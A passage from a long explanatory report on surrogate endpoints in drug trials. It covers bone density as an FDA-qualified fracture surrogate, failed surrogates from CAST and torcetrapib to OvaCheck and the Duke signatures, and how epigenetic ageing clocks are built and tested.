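"All clinical" leaves out spine fractures that show up only on an X-ray. A drug that raises hip density by 2.5% more than placebo passes every threshold except the one for hip fractures. Hip fractures do the most damage but are the rarest, so each trial measured its effect on them imprecisely and the band is wide.

Researchers often treat an R² of 0.65 as the threshold for a strong surrogate, though it isn't a regulatory rule. Diastolic blood pressure, a long-accepted surrogate for stroke, has an R² of only 0.58, according to the think tank IFP's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*. The confidence intervals in the table are wide because each trial contributes only one point to the plot, no matter how many people took part.

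Earlier scans predict fractures less accurately. At 12 months, R² was 0.59 for spine fractures and 0.27 for hip fractures. The thresholds were also lower, at 0.84% and 1.76%, because bones have had less time to gain density. A company that applied the two-year threshold to a one-year result would therefore be using too high a threshold.

Passing a threshold predicts some benefit, but the benefit may be small. Eastell, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of the Surrogate Threshold Effect for Change in Bone Mineral Density*, calculated how much a drug must increase bone mineral density to predict larger effects. The increase must be 3.0% to predict at least a 30% reduction in spine fractures, and 4.6% to predict at least a 50% reduction. To predict a 30% reduction in hip fractures, it must be 5.8%, which is larger than the increase in any of the 16 drug trials they analysed.

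Eastell and colleagues also checked the thresholds against fracture results. They examined every combination of trial and fracture type in which the drug passed the threshold and the trial had enough fractures to detect an effect. The drug significantly reduced fractures in 27 of 28 combinations from the trials used to set the thresholds, and in 10 of 11 from other trials.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The team judged whether a trial had enough fractures by using the effect size observed in that same trial. A trial that passes this check will nearly always have a statistically significant result, so the check removed most of the results that could have counted against the thresholds.

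Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, asked how small a bone density trial could be. For each past trial and sample size, they drew 1,000 random samples of participants and compared each sample's density result with the full trial's fracture result. With about 500 people, at least 90% of the simulated trials gave the right answer for every hip and clinical fracture study and for nine of the 11 spine fracture studies. These results show that a small trial can measure density well enough, but they can't show whether density will predict fractures for a new kind of drug.

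### What the regulator accepted

On 19 December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified hip bone density as a surrogate for fractures in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Companies can now use the percentage change in total hip bone density over 24 months, measured by DXA (a low-dose X-ray scan), in place of fractures in phase III trials.

Measuring bone density instead of fractures could make trials far smaller. IFP estimates that a typical phase III fracture trial enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, more than Cummings and Kritchevsky estimate, and costs over $500 million. It expects a density trial to need 500 to 1,000 people and cost less than $100 million.

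Qualification took 12 years, even though doctors had used density scans since the 1980s and the trials were already complete. Drug companies and research groups held the records separately, and the SABRE team spent years finding them and negotiating access. Its total budget was about $2 million. IFP expects qualifying a newly discovered biomarker to take several decades under the current system, because researchers would first have to run the trials.

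A smaller trial also gives less information about safety. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib raised bone density and reduced fractures in a programme of more than 16,000 women, but the company abandoned it after an analysis showed an increased risk of stroke. If a drug causes one extra stroke for every 200 people who take it, and 250 of the 500 people in a bone-density trial take it, there would be about one extra stroke, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

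The FDA's decision also concerns the average effect in a group of patients. In *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, Kawaguchi (2026) stresses that the decision doesn't establish that one woman's gain in density predicts whether she will break a bone. A doctor therefore can't use the thresholds to judge whether a drug is working for a particular patient.

### Combining several early measurements

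When a treatment works by several routes, a single surrogate may miss some of them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposes combining many short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Researchers first fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measurements, using a reference group for which both are known. They then apply the model to everyone in a new trial and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

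Suppose a job-training programme raises employment by 10 percentage points at six months and 8 points at 18 months. In the reference group, being employed at six months predicts a 15-point increase in the share of the next nine years spent in work, and being employed at 18 months predicts a further 30 points. The programme's predicted long-term effect is therefore 0.10 × 15 + 0.08 × 30 = 3.9 points.

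The prediction is right only if three assumptions hold. Treatment must have been assigned at random or effectively so. The early measurements must together capture every route by which the treatment affects the outcome, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set. The relationship between the early measurements and the later outcome must be the same in the reference group as in the trial.

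Using several measurements makes the second assumption more plausible. In the heart attack example, an index that combined blood pressure with a test of blood clotting could have predicted the rise to 11%. But somebody would have had to think of measuring clotting, and adding other measurements to an index doesn't reveal a harm that nobody measures.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised job-training programme in California with nine years of employment records. Using only the first year and a half of records, they found that the index closely predicted the programme's effect on average employment over the full nine years. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate, because the index leaves out the luck that later affects people's careers. That extra precision depends on the assumptions being true. The test was also fairly easy, because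 predicting deaths from blood tests requires a much larger inference than predicting later employment from early employment.

### When the mechanism is new

All these methods rely on data from treatments already tried, so they may not work for a drug that acts in a new way. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) tested this for bone density in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*. Of the 22 placebo-controlled trials, 17 involved antiresorptives, drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. When they fitted the line to these drugs alone, R² for spine fractures at two years was 0.78, compared with 0.73 for all drugs, and the threshold barely changed.

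Results for the newer drugs mostly fit the line. Romosozumab, which also builds new bone, raised hip density by about 6% in a year, far more than any other drug, and its fracture results still fell inside the band. Drugs that mimic parathyroid hormone prevented more spine fractures than their density gains predicted. But only two of the trials with two-year scans tested anything other than an antiresorptive, which is too few to fit a separate line.

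Sodium fluoride was the exception among the 11 outside results. It raised bone density by 4.5%, well past the threshold, yet non-vertebral fractures were 3.2 times as common as on placebo. As IFP explains, fluoride changes the chemistry of the bone mineral, which makes bone denser but more brittle. The other drugs act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone, so their results could not be used to predict fluoride's effect on fractures.

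Eastell and colleagues reply that animal studies and bone biopsies would catch such a drug today. They would require evidence from animals that bone made denser by the drug is also stronger before anyone relied on a scan. That safeguard works because engineers can measure the force needed to break a treated rat's bone, but few other surrogates can be tested so directly.

A reviewer can check any surrogate for this weakness by leaving out one class of drugs, refitting the line and seeing whether it predicts that class's results. A line that fails for an existing class deserves little trust for a mechanism that an AI has just proposed. This check is impossible for the anti-inflammatory pill, because ageing research has no such line to refit.

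## Surrogate endpoints that failed in medicine

Many treatments, including sodium fluoride, improved an early measurement, but when researchers counted the final outcome, they found that the treatments had failed or, in some cases, killed people. The reasoning behind most of these treatments was sensible, and experienced doctors believed it. A few surrogates, though, have remained reliable for decades.

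### Heart rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with more of them are more likely to die suddenly, and an extra beat can trigger fibrillation, a quivering in which the heart pumps no blood. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives.

The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed abnormal heart rhythms well. The FDA approved both for dangerous or troublesome rhythms, and many doctors also gave them to patients with no symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

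The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. It randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, so the surrogate had improved in every participant. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 people on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch. A third drug, moricizine, also did harm. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it.

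Abnormal heart rhythms killed 43 people on encainide or flecainide and 16 on placebo, so the drugs probably caused the kind of death they were meant to prevent. Maloney suggests the drugs can make fibrillation more likely when part of the heart isn't getting enough blood, but the researchers never established the mechanism.

A small trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had already produced a warning. John Hampton, who helped to run it, recalls in the James Lind Library that in 1980 his team gave 95 heart attack patients either lorcainide or a placebo. Lorcainide reduced serious rhythm disturbances, but 9 of the 48 patients taking it died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The team hadn't planned to compare deaths, and they put the difference down to chance. Several journals rejected the paper, which wasn't published until 1993.

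*Outcome based subgroup analysis* calculates that chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. By the sixth week, the team could record the heart rhythms of only 24 lorcainide patients and 34 placebo patients, because the rest had died or dropped out. Lorcainide may therefore have looked better partly because some of the sickest patients were missing from the comparison.

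Adding up the deaths in all the small trials would have taken little work. A 1988 review did this for 14 trials of lidocaine, an older drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and found that the odds of early death were about a third higher on the drug. The confidence interval ran from 2% lower to 95% higher, so the result didn't prove harm, but it was a reason to count deaths in a larger trial.

Doctors also seemed to agree more than they did. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells philosopher Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the FDA and drug companies held to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could use a surrogate, the suppression of extra heartbeats. Most speakers favoured the surrogate, and the chairman, who had company support, repeatedly prevented critical discussion. The FDA accepted the surrogate even though several of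 its staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats didn't guarantee a benefit.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied CAST's result too widely, to people with kinds of heart disease that the trial hadn't studied.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into more harmful ones.

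In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took atorvastatin, and half of them also took torcetrapib. Within a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and cut LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by 25%. The researchers had planned an average follow-up of four and a half years but stopped the trial after about 18 months. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reports 93 deaths among the 7,533 people on torcetrapib and 59 among the 7,534 on atorvastatin alone. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 6.2% of the torcetrapib group and 5.0% of the atorvastatin-only group.

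Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. But the rise in blood pressure can't easily explain the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports a death rate of 1.5% among the patients whose blood pressure rose least, compared with 0.9% among the others.

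*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects can't be the whole explanation, because they would also have had to cancel the benefit expected from better cholesterol. If the cholesterol changes had halved the risk, for example, the side effects would have had to multiply it by 2.5 to leave it 25% higher. A 5 mm Hg rise in blood pressure would normally increase the risk by only about a tenth.

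Later drugs that blocked CETP without torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure support this argument. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 25%, yet 8.3% of patients had a cardiovascular event, compared with 8.0% on placebo. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL, but the event rate was 12.9%, compared with 12.8% on placebo. Anacetrapib doubled HDL and cut events by 9%, but it also lowered harmful cholesterol by enough to cut events by about 10% in a statin trial. Raising HDL seems to have added no benefit, and genetic studies also suggest that HDL itself doesn't protect people.

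Two smaller trials of torcetrapib had results that could have served as a warning, but they ran at the same time as ILLUMINATE and their results came out only after it had closed. Armitage and colleagues describe how researchers gave torcetrapib or a placebo to about 1,650 people and measured their neck arteries by ultrasound. The artery walls were no healthier on torcetrapib, and blood pressure rose in both trials.

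A trial reported in November 2026 shows that a surrogate can fail even with strong genetic support. Human genetics had long suggested that lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, causes heart disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) describes a seven-year trial of the drug pelacarsen in more than 8,300 adults who already had cardiovascular disease. The drug lowered Lp(a) by 78% but didn't delay heart attacks, strokes, urgent artery procedures or cardiovascular deaths. One guess is that treatment came too late for people whose arteries were already diseased.

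### Lower blood sugar in ACCORD

High blood sugar damages blood vessels, and people with type 2 diabetes have more heart attacks if they have a high HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to near normal would protect them. Within a year, the typical HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

After an average of three and a half years, 257 of the 5,128 people on intensive treatment had died, compared with 203 of the 5,123 on standard treatment, and the researchers stopped the intensive treatment. Slightly fewer people on intensive treatment had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes (352 against 371). That group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks but more cardiovascular deaths.

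Nobody has established the cause of the extra deaths. Blood sugar fell low enough to need medical help in about 10% of the intensive group and 3.5% of the standard group, but researchers couldn't attribute most of the extra deaths to these episodes in later analyses. The risk of death was greatest for people whose blood sugar stayed high despite intensive treatment.

The choice of patients and the speed of treatment may also have mattered. The ADVANCE trial lowered blood sugar more gradually in a similar number of people and found no extra deaths. In the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which enrolled people soon after diagnosis, a clear reduction in heart attacks and deaths appeared only after ten more years of follow-up. HbA1c predicts damage to the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys better than it predicts death, so a reviewer has to ask which final outcome a surrogate is meant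 to predict.

An earlier pilot trial in 153 American veterans had found weak evidence of harm. New cardiovascular events occurred in 24 of the 75 men on intensive treatment and 16 of the 78 on standard treatment. That difference could easily have been due to chance, and only a much larger trial could settle the question.

### Fluoride and bone density

Fluoride stimulates the cells that build bone, so doctors expected it to prevent fractures. Riggs and colleagues (1990) ran a four-year trial in which 202 women with osteoporosis took calcium, half with sodium fluoride and half with a placebo. Fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35%.

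The women on fluoride had 163 new spine fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo. The denser bone was also more brittle.

A second scan could have raised doubts, because density in the shaft of a forearm bone fell by 4%. The dense outer bone that gives limbs much of their strength was thinning while the spongy bone of the spine became denser. Tests of bone strength in animals could also have raised doubts. The dose, 75 mg a day, may also have been too high, although trials of lower doses have given mixed results.

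### Removing amyloid in Alzheimer's disease

Clumps of a protein called amyloid build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and rare mutations that increase amyloid cause the disease early in life. Researchers therefore expected antibodies that clear amyloid to slow mental decline. All three drugs in the table cleared a lot of amyloid within 18 months. Doctors rated decline on an 18-point scale that covers memory and daily life, where a higher score is worse.

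| Drug and trial | People on drug / placebo | Fall in amyloid on drug | Points of decline on drug / placebo | Effect on decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, high dose (EMERGE) | 547 / 548 | 71% | 1.35 / 1.74 | 22% slower |
| Aducanumab, high dose (ENGAGE) | 555 / 545 | 59% | 1.59 / 1.56 | 2% faster |
| Lecanemab (Clarity AD) | 898 / 897 | 71% | 1.21 / 1.66 | 27% slower |
| Donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2) | 860 / 876 | 84% | 1.72 / 2.42 | 29% slower |

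The two aducanumab trials had almost the same design, so their conflicting results were a reason for doubt. Biogen, the manufacturer, argued that the results differed because fewer ENGAGE patients had received the full dose for long enough. In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could reasonably serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA still approved aducanumab in June 2021, on the grounds that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and three of the advisers resigned.

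Lecanemab and donanemab later slowed decline in large trials, which makes the FDA's reasoning look better than it did in 2021. In the table, the drugs that removed the most amyloid also slowed decline the most. But another antibody, gantenerumab, doesn't fit this pattern. In two trials with 1,965 people, it removed about as much amyloid as lecanemab, though more slowly, and it slowed decline by only 6–8%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

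The benefits are also small. Lecanemab's advantage was 0.45 points after 18 months, and researchers often treat about one point as the smallest change that matters to a patient. Brain scans showed swelling in about 13% of people on lecanemab and 24% on donanemab, compared with about 2% on placebo. Amyloid starts to build up more than a decade before symptoms, so removing it earlier may do more good. A trial in people with no symptoms could test that, but it would take years.

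### Slower tumour growth and longer survival

Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows by a set amount or the patient dies. Doctors can see growth on a scan months or years before they can compare deaths, and a growing tumour is usually a bad sign.

A drug can delay a cancer's growth and still shorten patients' lives. In the BELLINI trial, patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, took either venetoclax or a placebo alongside standard drugs. Venetoclax roughly doubled the typical time before the cancer progressed, from about 11 months to 22. But the trial also counted deaths from the start, and at an early analysis 41 of the 194 people on venetoclax had died, compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo. Infections accounted for many of the extra deaths.

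More often, researchers can't tell whether a drug that delays tumour growth also lengthens life. Suppose a drug delays progression from 5 months to 7, and patients in both groups live another 20 months after progression. Typical survival rises from 25 months to 27. By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial would need about 280 progression events to detect the delay but roughly 5,300 deaths to detect the longer survival. The survival difference is even harder to detect if control patients switch to the new drug when their tumours grow.

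On 15 November 2026, the FDA refused to approve ivonescimab for people with a form of lung cancer that had grown despite an earlier targeted drug. *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that adding ivonescimab to chemotherapy delayed progression or death by more than two months. According to the drug's developer, Summit, the FDA decided that this delay alone didn't show that the benefits outweighed the risks.

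The HARMONi trial enrolled 438 people. At the main analysis, the hazard ratio for death was 0.79, with a confidence interval that just included 1 (no effect). secwatch.observer's *FDA issues Complete Response Letter for Summit's ivonescimab BLA in EGFR-mutant NSCLC* (2026), a summary of Summit's filing, gives a ratio of 0.76 after longer follow-up. In *Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab* (2026), the oncologist Natasha Leighl argues that the survival difference is real and that the later data are stronger.

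Leighl has a point, since longer follow-up means more deaths to compare. But Summit hadn't planned the later analysis, and a company that can keep checking until a result looks good will get more false positives. The trial was also too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.79, it would have needed about 560 deaths, more than the number of people in it. The missed target is therefore weak evidence that ivonescimab doesn't lengthen life.

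In other lung cancer patients, ivonescimab has lengthened survival compared with Keytruda, a widely used cancer drug (Gardner 2026, *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit*). This makes a benefit in HARMONi's patients more plausible, but those patients had a different form of the disease and had already taken other drugs.

### Two biomarkers that collapsed

Some biomarkers fail because the measurement is wrong. In 2002 Petricoin and colleagues described a blood test for ovarian cancer. It relied on the idea that tumours change the mix of proteins in the blood. A machine measured about 15,000 points in each blood sample, and a computer searched for a combination that separated 50 women with cancer from 50 without. On 116 new samples, the test found all 50 cancers and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 66 women. A company prepared to sell it as OvaCheck.

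Even if those figures were right, the test would have caused many false alarms. Among 100,000 older women, about 40 have ovarian cancer at any one time. A test that wrongly flags 3 women in 66 would give about 4,500 healthy women a positive result.

The statistician Keith Baggerly and colleagues then reanalysed data that the developers had posted online, and found they could separate the cancer samples from the others using parts of the signal that contained only machine noise. Noise can't reveal a tumour, so the separation probably came from a batch effect, meaning that the laboratory had handled the two groups differently, for example by running them on different days.

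A search through 15,000 measurements will also find some combinations that fit 100 women by luck, which is called overfitting. Testing on new samples guards against overfitting but not against a batch effect that is present in both sets. Running the samples in random order and repeating the test at another hospital would have exposed the problem. In 2004 the FDA told the company that OvaCheck needed FDA clearance, and the test never went on sale.

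A similar failure reached patients at Duke University. Potti and colleagues reported in 2006 that patterns of gene activity in laboratory cancer cells could predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Duke began three trials that used these patterns to choose treatments, and more than 100 people enrolled.

Baggerly and his colleague Kevin Coombes tried to reproduce the results from the published data. Some gene lists were off by one row, so the paper named the wrong genes. In places, someone had swapped the labels for "sensitive" and "resistant", which could have led doctors to give patients the drug least likely to help them. The software also let the test samples influence the model, so they weren't an independent check. When Baggerly and Coombes kept the test samples separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

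Duke paused the trials in 2009, restarted them after a review and ended them in 2010. Federal investigators later found that Potti had falsified data. Anyone with the raw data and the complete code could have found the errors before the first patient enrolled, but Baggerly and Coombes didn't have the code and needed many months to find them.

### Surrogates that worked

Doctors treating HIV relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, before adopting a stronger surrogate, viral load, which is the amount of virus in the blood. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 people, starting the drug zidovudine early raised CD4 counts, but 92% of the early starters were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited.

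Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, directly measures the cause of AIDS. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 people with HIV, 60% of those who took indinavir with two other drugs had very little virus after 24 weeks, compared with 9% of those who took only the two other drugs. Over the whole trial, 6% of people on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% on two. Results like these persuaded the FDA to approve HIV drugs based on their effect on viral load.

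Much more evidence supports blood pressure as a surrogate. A 2021 analysis of 48 trials, which covered several classes of drug and about 345,000 people, found that each 5 mm Hg reduction cut major cardiovascular events by about 10%. But in the ALLHAT trial, doxazosin, which also lowers blood pressure, led to twice as much heart failure as an older drug, though blood pressure in the two groups differed by only 2–3 mm Hg.

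Silverman and colleagues (2016) combined 49 trials with about 312,000 people. For each 1 mmol/L drop in LDL cholesterol, statins cut major vascular events by 23%. Other treatments that help the liver clear LDL from the blood, including diet, surgery and the drug ezetimibe, cut them by 25%. The close match suggests that the benefit comes from lowering LDL. The FDA trusts LDL enough that in July 2026 it approved a new pill, enlicitide, based on two trials that measured cholesterol (Steinzor (2026), in *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*).

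LDL cholesterol also sometimes fails as a surrogate. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowered it by about 13% in the Women's Health Initiative, but 188 of 8,506 women on the hormones had coronary events, compared with 147 of 8,102 on placebo. Evacetrapib appeared to lower LDL by 37% without preventing cardiovascular events. Armitage and colleagues point out that apolipoprotein B, which reflects the number of harmful particles, fell by only 19%. From that they would have expected about 9% fewer events, which a short trial could miss.

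### How strong accepted surrogates are

Most surrogates have much less evidence behind them than these three. Wallach and colleagues (2024) examined 37 surrogates that the FDA accepts for chronic diseases other than cancer. They found no meta-analysis of trials that compared the surrogate with a final outcome for 22 of the 37. For the other 15, they found 59 surrogate–outcome pairs with a reported correlation, and only 10 of those pairs had at least one strong correlation.

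Surrogates also have a weak record in cancer. Prasad and colleagues (2015) collected 65 correlations between a surrogate and survival, and 34 were low. Kim and Prasad (2015) followed up 36 cancer drug approvals that the FDA based on surrogates between 2008 and 2012. After a typical wait of more than four years, later trials had shown longer survival for five and no improvement for 18, while the effect of the other 13 was still unknown. As HARMONi shows, some of the trials that found no improvement may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

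Surrogates also tend to make treatments look more effective. Ciani and colleagues (2013) compared 84 trials that used a surrogate as their main measure with 101 that used an outcome patients care about, and estimated that effects were about 47% larger in the surrogate trials. The two groups tested different treatments, so the surrogates may not account for the whole gap.

The table matches each kind of failure to a check that can detect it.

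| Kind of failure | Examples | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The marker doesn't cause the outcome | HDL cholesterol | See whether drugs that change the marker in different ways all improve the outcome |
| The treatment does harm by another route | Encainide and flecainide, venetoclax | Count deaths and serious illnesses in every trial, however small, and pool them |
| The dose or population is wrong | Possibly ACCORD and fluoride | Test several doses in the kinds of patient who will take the treatment |
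| The follow-up is too short | Blood sugar in the UK Prospective Diabetes Study | Calculate in advance how many events the trial needs, and keep following people after it ends |
| The measurement is bad | OvaCheck, the Duke signatures | Run samples in random order, repeat the test in another laboratory, and rerun the analysis from the raw data |

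## Measuring ageing early

No early measurement of ageing has a track record like that of blood pressure or LDL cholesterol. Researchers who want to know within a year whether the anti-inflammatory pill works will probably use an ageing clock, usually calculated from a blood sample. Two clocks can give opposite results from the same samples, so it matters how researchers built each one and what they have tested it against.

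### How researchers build a clock

Most ageing clocks use DNA methylation. Cells attach chemical tags, called methyl groups, to their DNA, and these tags help control which genes are active. The share of tagged DNA rises with age at some sites and falls at others. Researchers build an epigenetic clock by measuring many thousands of sites in people whose age or later health they know. A computer then picks the sites that best predict that age or health and gives each one a weight.

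The result is a formula. A toy clock with only two sites might be:

clock age = 20 + 60 × A − 30 × B

A and B are the shares of DNA tagged at each site. Someone with A = 0.70 and B = 0.20 scores 20 + 42 − 6 = 56. If that person is 50, their age on the clock is six years above their actual age.

What the score means depends on what the formula was trained to predict. *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging* (Waziry, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how three of the best-known clocks were trained, and the table compares them with the older kind.

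| Clock | What it learned to predict | People in the training data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath, Hannum | Calendar age | People of known age | Years |
| PhenoAge | Risk of death, by way of nine blood chemistry markers and age | 9,926 US adults with 23 years of death records, plus two groups with methylation data | Years |
| GrimAge | Risk of death, by way of eight blood proteins, smoking history, age and sex | 2,356 adults in the Framingham Heart Study | Years |
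| DunedinPACE | Speed of decline in 19 blood and organ-function tests between ages 26 and 45 | 817 New Zealanders | Years of ageing per calendar year |

A perfect clock trained on calendar age would give every 50-year-old a score of 50, including those about to die. Only such a clock's errors can provide information about health, and many of those errors are random. Herzog, Poganik and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarkers of Aging–NIA Joint Symposium 2024*, cite an estimate that chance changes in methylation account for up to 75% of the accuracy of Horvath's clock. Chance changes build up steadily, so they are good for estimating age, but a drug could improve someone's health without affecting those changes.

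PhenoAge and GrimAge avoid this problem because they were trained on deaths, but they also reflect whatever else went with early death in the training data, such as smoking. DunedinPACE was trained on people who all gave blood at 45, so it couldn't simply learn to recognise age. A score of 1.0 is the typical pace of ageing, and 0.97 is 3% slower.

Protein clocks work the same way but use the levels of proteins in the blood. Some proteins come mainly from one organ, so a single sample can give separate scores for organs such as the heart and the kidneys. Herzog and colleagues think these scores could help show which organs a treatment affects. However, some blood proteins rise during a passing infection, so a protein clock's score may partly reflect a cold rather than ageing. Protein and methylation clocks also overlap, since GrimAge uses methylation to estimate protein levels.

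### Four tests for a clock

A clock has to pass four tests before it can serve as a surrogate.

| Test | Passed so far? |
|---|---|
| Repeat measurements of one sample give nearly the same score | Yes, for the newer clocks |
| The score predicts disease and death | Yes, for clocks trained on death or pace, but they add little to age and sex |
| The score improves when people have a treatment that works | Partly. Clocks respond to some treatments but not to others |
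| The size of the improvement predicts the size of the benefit | No |

On the toy clock, a laboratory error of 0.05 at site A shifts the score by three years. Newer versions of the clocks combine patterns across many sites, so an error at one site matters less.

Errors also average out in a large group. If each score is typically off by three years, the change between two scores is off by about four, but the average change in 200 people is off by only about 0.3. A clock can therefore be accurate enough for a trial but useless to a customer who buys tests before and after taking a supplement. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) points out that no independent body has validated any of the tests on sale.

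### Predicting death in Berlin

The best side-by-side comparison of predictors comes from the Berlin Aging Study II. An expert panel had chosen 14 biomarkers for ageing trials, including an epigenetic clock, grip strength, walking speed, blood pressure and frailty. *Comparing fourteen consensus biomarkers of aging* (Vetter, Junge and colleagues, 2026) checked how well each predicted death among 1,671 people aged 60 to 80 at the start, 316 of whom had died by October 2025.

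DunedinPACE, the epigenetic clock in the main analysis, was the strongest predictor of death. In a model that included 12 of the markers, people who scored one standard deviation higher on DunedinPACE died at a 40% higher rate (95% confidence interval 11–75%). Grip strength, balance, a test of mental speed and the inflammatory protein IL-6 also predicted death after the team adjusted for age, sex and habits such as smoking. Walking speed, frailty and blood pressure did not. Of the other epigenetic clocks the team tried, only GrimAge predicted death.

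The clock's lead is less secure than the ranking suggests, because only 1,083 people had methylation data, and 90 of them died. The markers also added little to age and sex, which a doctor already knows. Vetter and colleagues measured this with the C-index, roughly the chance that a model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two people dies first. Guessing scores 0.50. Twelve markers together scored 0.65, age and sex alone scored about 0.66, and the markers combined with age and sex scored 0.70.

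The result for blood pressure shows why ranking measures by how well they predict death is a poor way to choose surrogates. Blood pressure didn't predict death in this fairly healthy group, yet dozens of trials have shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes. DunedinPACE predicts death well, but nobody has shown that lowering it helps people live longer.

### What moves the clocks

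*Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check of whether clocks respond to treatment. The team's database, TranslAGE, holds 3,128 blood samples from 51 studies of treatments proposed to extend life or improve health, from vegan diets and fish oil to rapamycin and gene therapy. The team calculated the same 16 clocks for every study, removed the effect of calendar age and expressed all the changes in standard deviations.

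Across the 16 clocks, 19 interventions lowered epigenetic age, and 13 of those results held after correction for the number of tests. Five raised it, with three results holding after correction, and 26 had no clear effect. The published counts omit one study. Epigenetic age fell by 0.06 standard deviations on average. Sehgal and colleagues equate 0.2 standard deviations with about one year on the common clocks, so the average fall was about three or four months.

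The test behind those counts was lenient because it treated the 16 clocks as independent evidence about an intervention. All 16 scores came from the same blood, so if chance shifts one clock, it will often shift several others.

The clocks trained on death or the pace of ageing responded most consistently. DunedinPACE fell significantly in 16 studies and rose in one, while the original clocks trained on calendar age went up and down without a pattern. More reliable versions of the clocks also tended to agree better with the other clocks. In 55% of the cases where the original Hannum clock changed significantly, most of the other clocks that changed agreed with it, compared with 90% for the newer version. Horvath's first clock was an exception, because its upgraded version agreed less with the others than the original did.

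Responses were much larger in ill people. The newer version of PhenoAge fell by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, or more than a year and a half, in the ten studies of people with a diagnosed disease, but by about 0.04 in the 41 studies of healthy people. No clock's average fall in healthy people was significant after correction, which is discouraging for a pill meant for them.

Sick people may respond more because they have more room to improve, as Sehgal and colleagues suggest. But the main tests compared people with themselves before treatment, rather than with untreated people. Patients often join a study when their illness is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway. The age given by a clock that tracks illness would then fall even if the treatment did nothing. The team did check four sets of untreated people and found no overall change, but that can't show what would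 have happened to the patients in the other studies without treatment. The team also didn't correct for batch effects across the studies, the problem that made OvaCheck look so accurate.

Drugs that block TNF, an inflammatory protein, gave the most consistent result. They lowered the readings of nearly all the clocks trained to predict death or the pace of ageing, both in patients with arthritis and in those with inflammatory bowel disease. This looks promising for the anti-inflammatory pill, but one version of GrimAge includes an estimate of C-reactive protein, a standard marker of inflammation. A drug that reduces inflammation could lower that clock's reading without slowing other aspects of ageing. For the pill, a lower reading would therefore add little to what the blood test for inflammation had already shown.

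The clocks gave conflicting results for senolytics, drugs meant to kill worn-out cells that have stopped dividing. In five studies, GrimAge often moved in the opposite direction from other clocks, and one clock rose in some studies and fell in others. A company testing a senolytic could therefore choose a clock to support almost any claim about the drug.

Sehgal and colleagues say it is still unclear whether short-term changes in a clock lead to less disease or longer life. Nobody has established how large a change must be to matter to a patient. Some of the team work for TruDiagnostic, a testing company that supplied part of the data.

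### The calorie restriction trial

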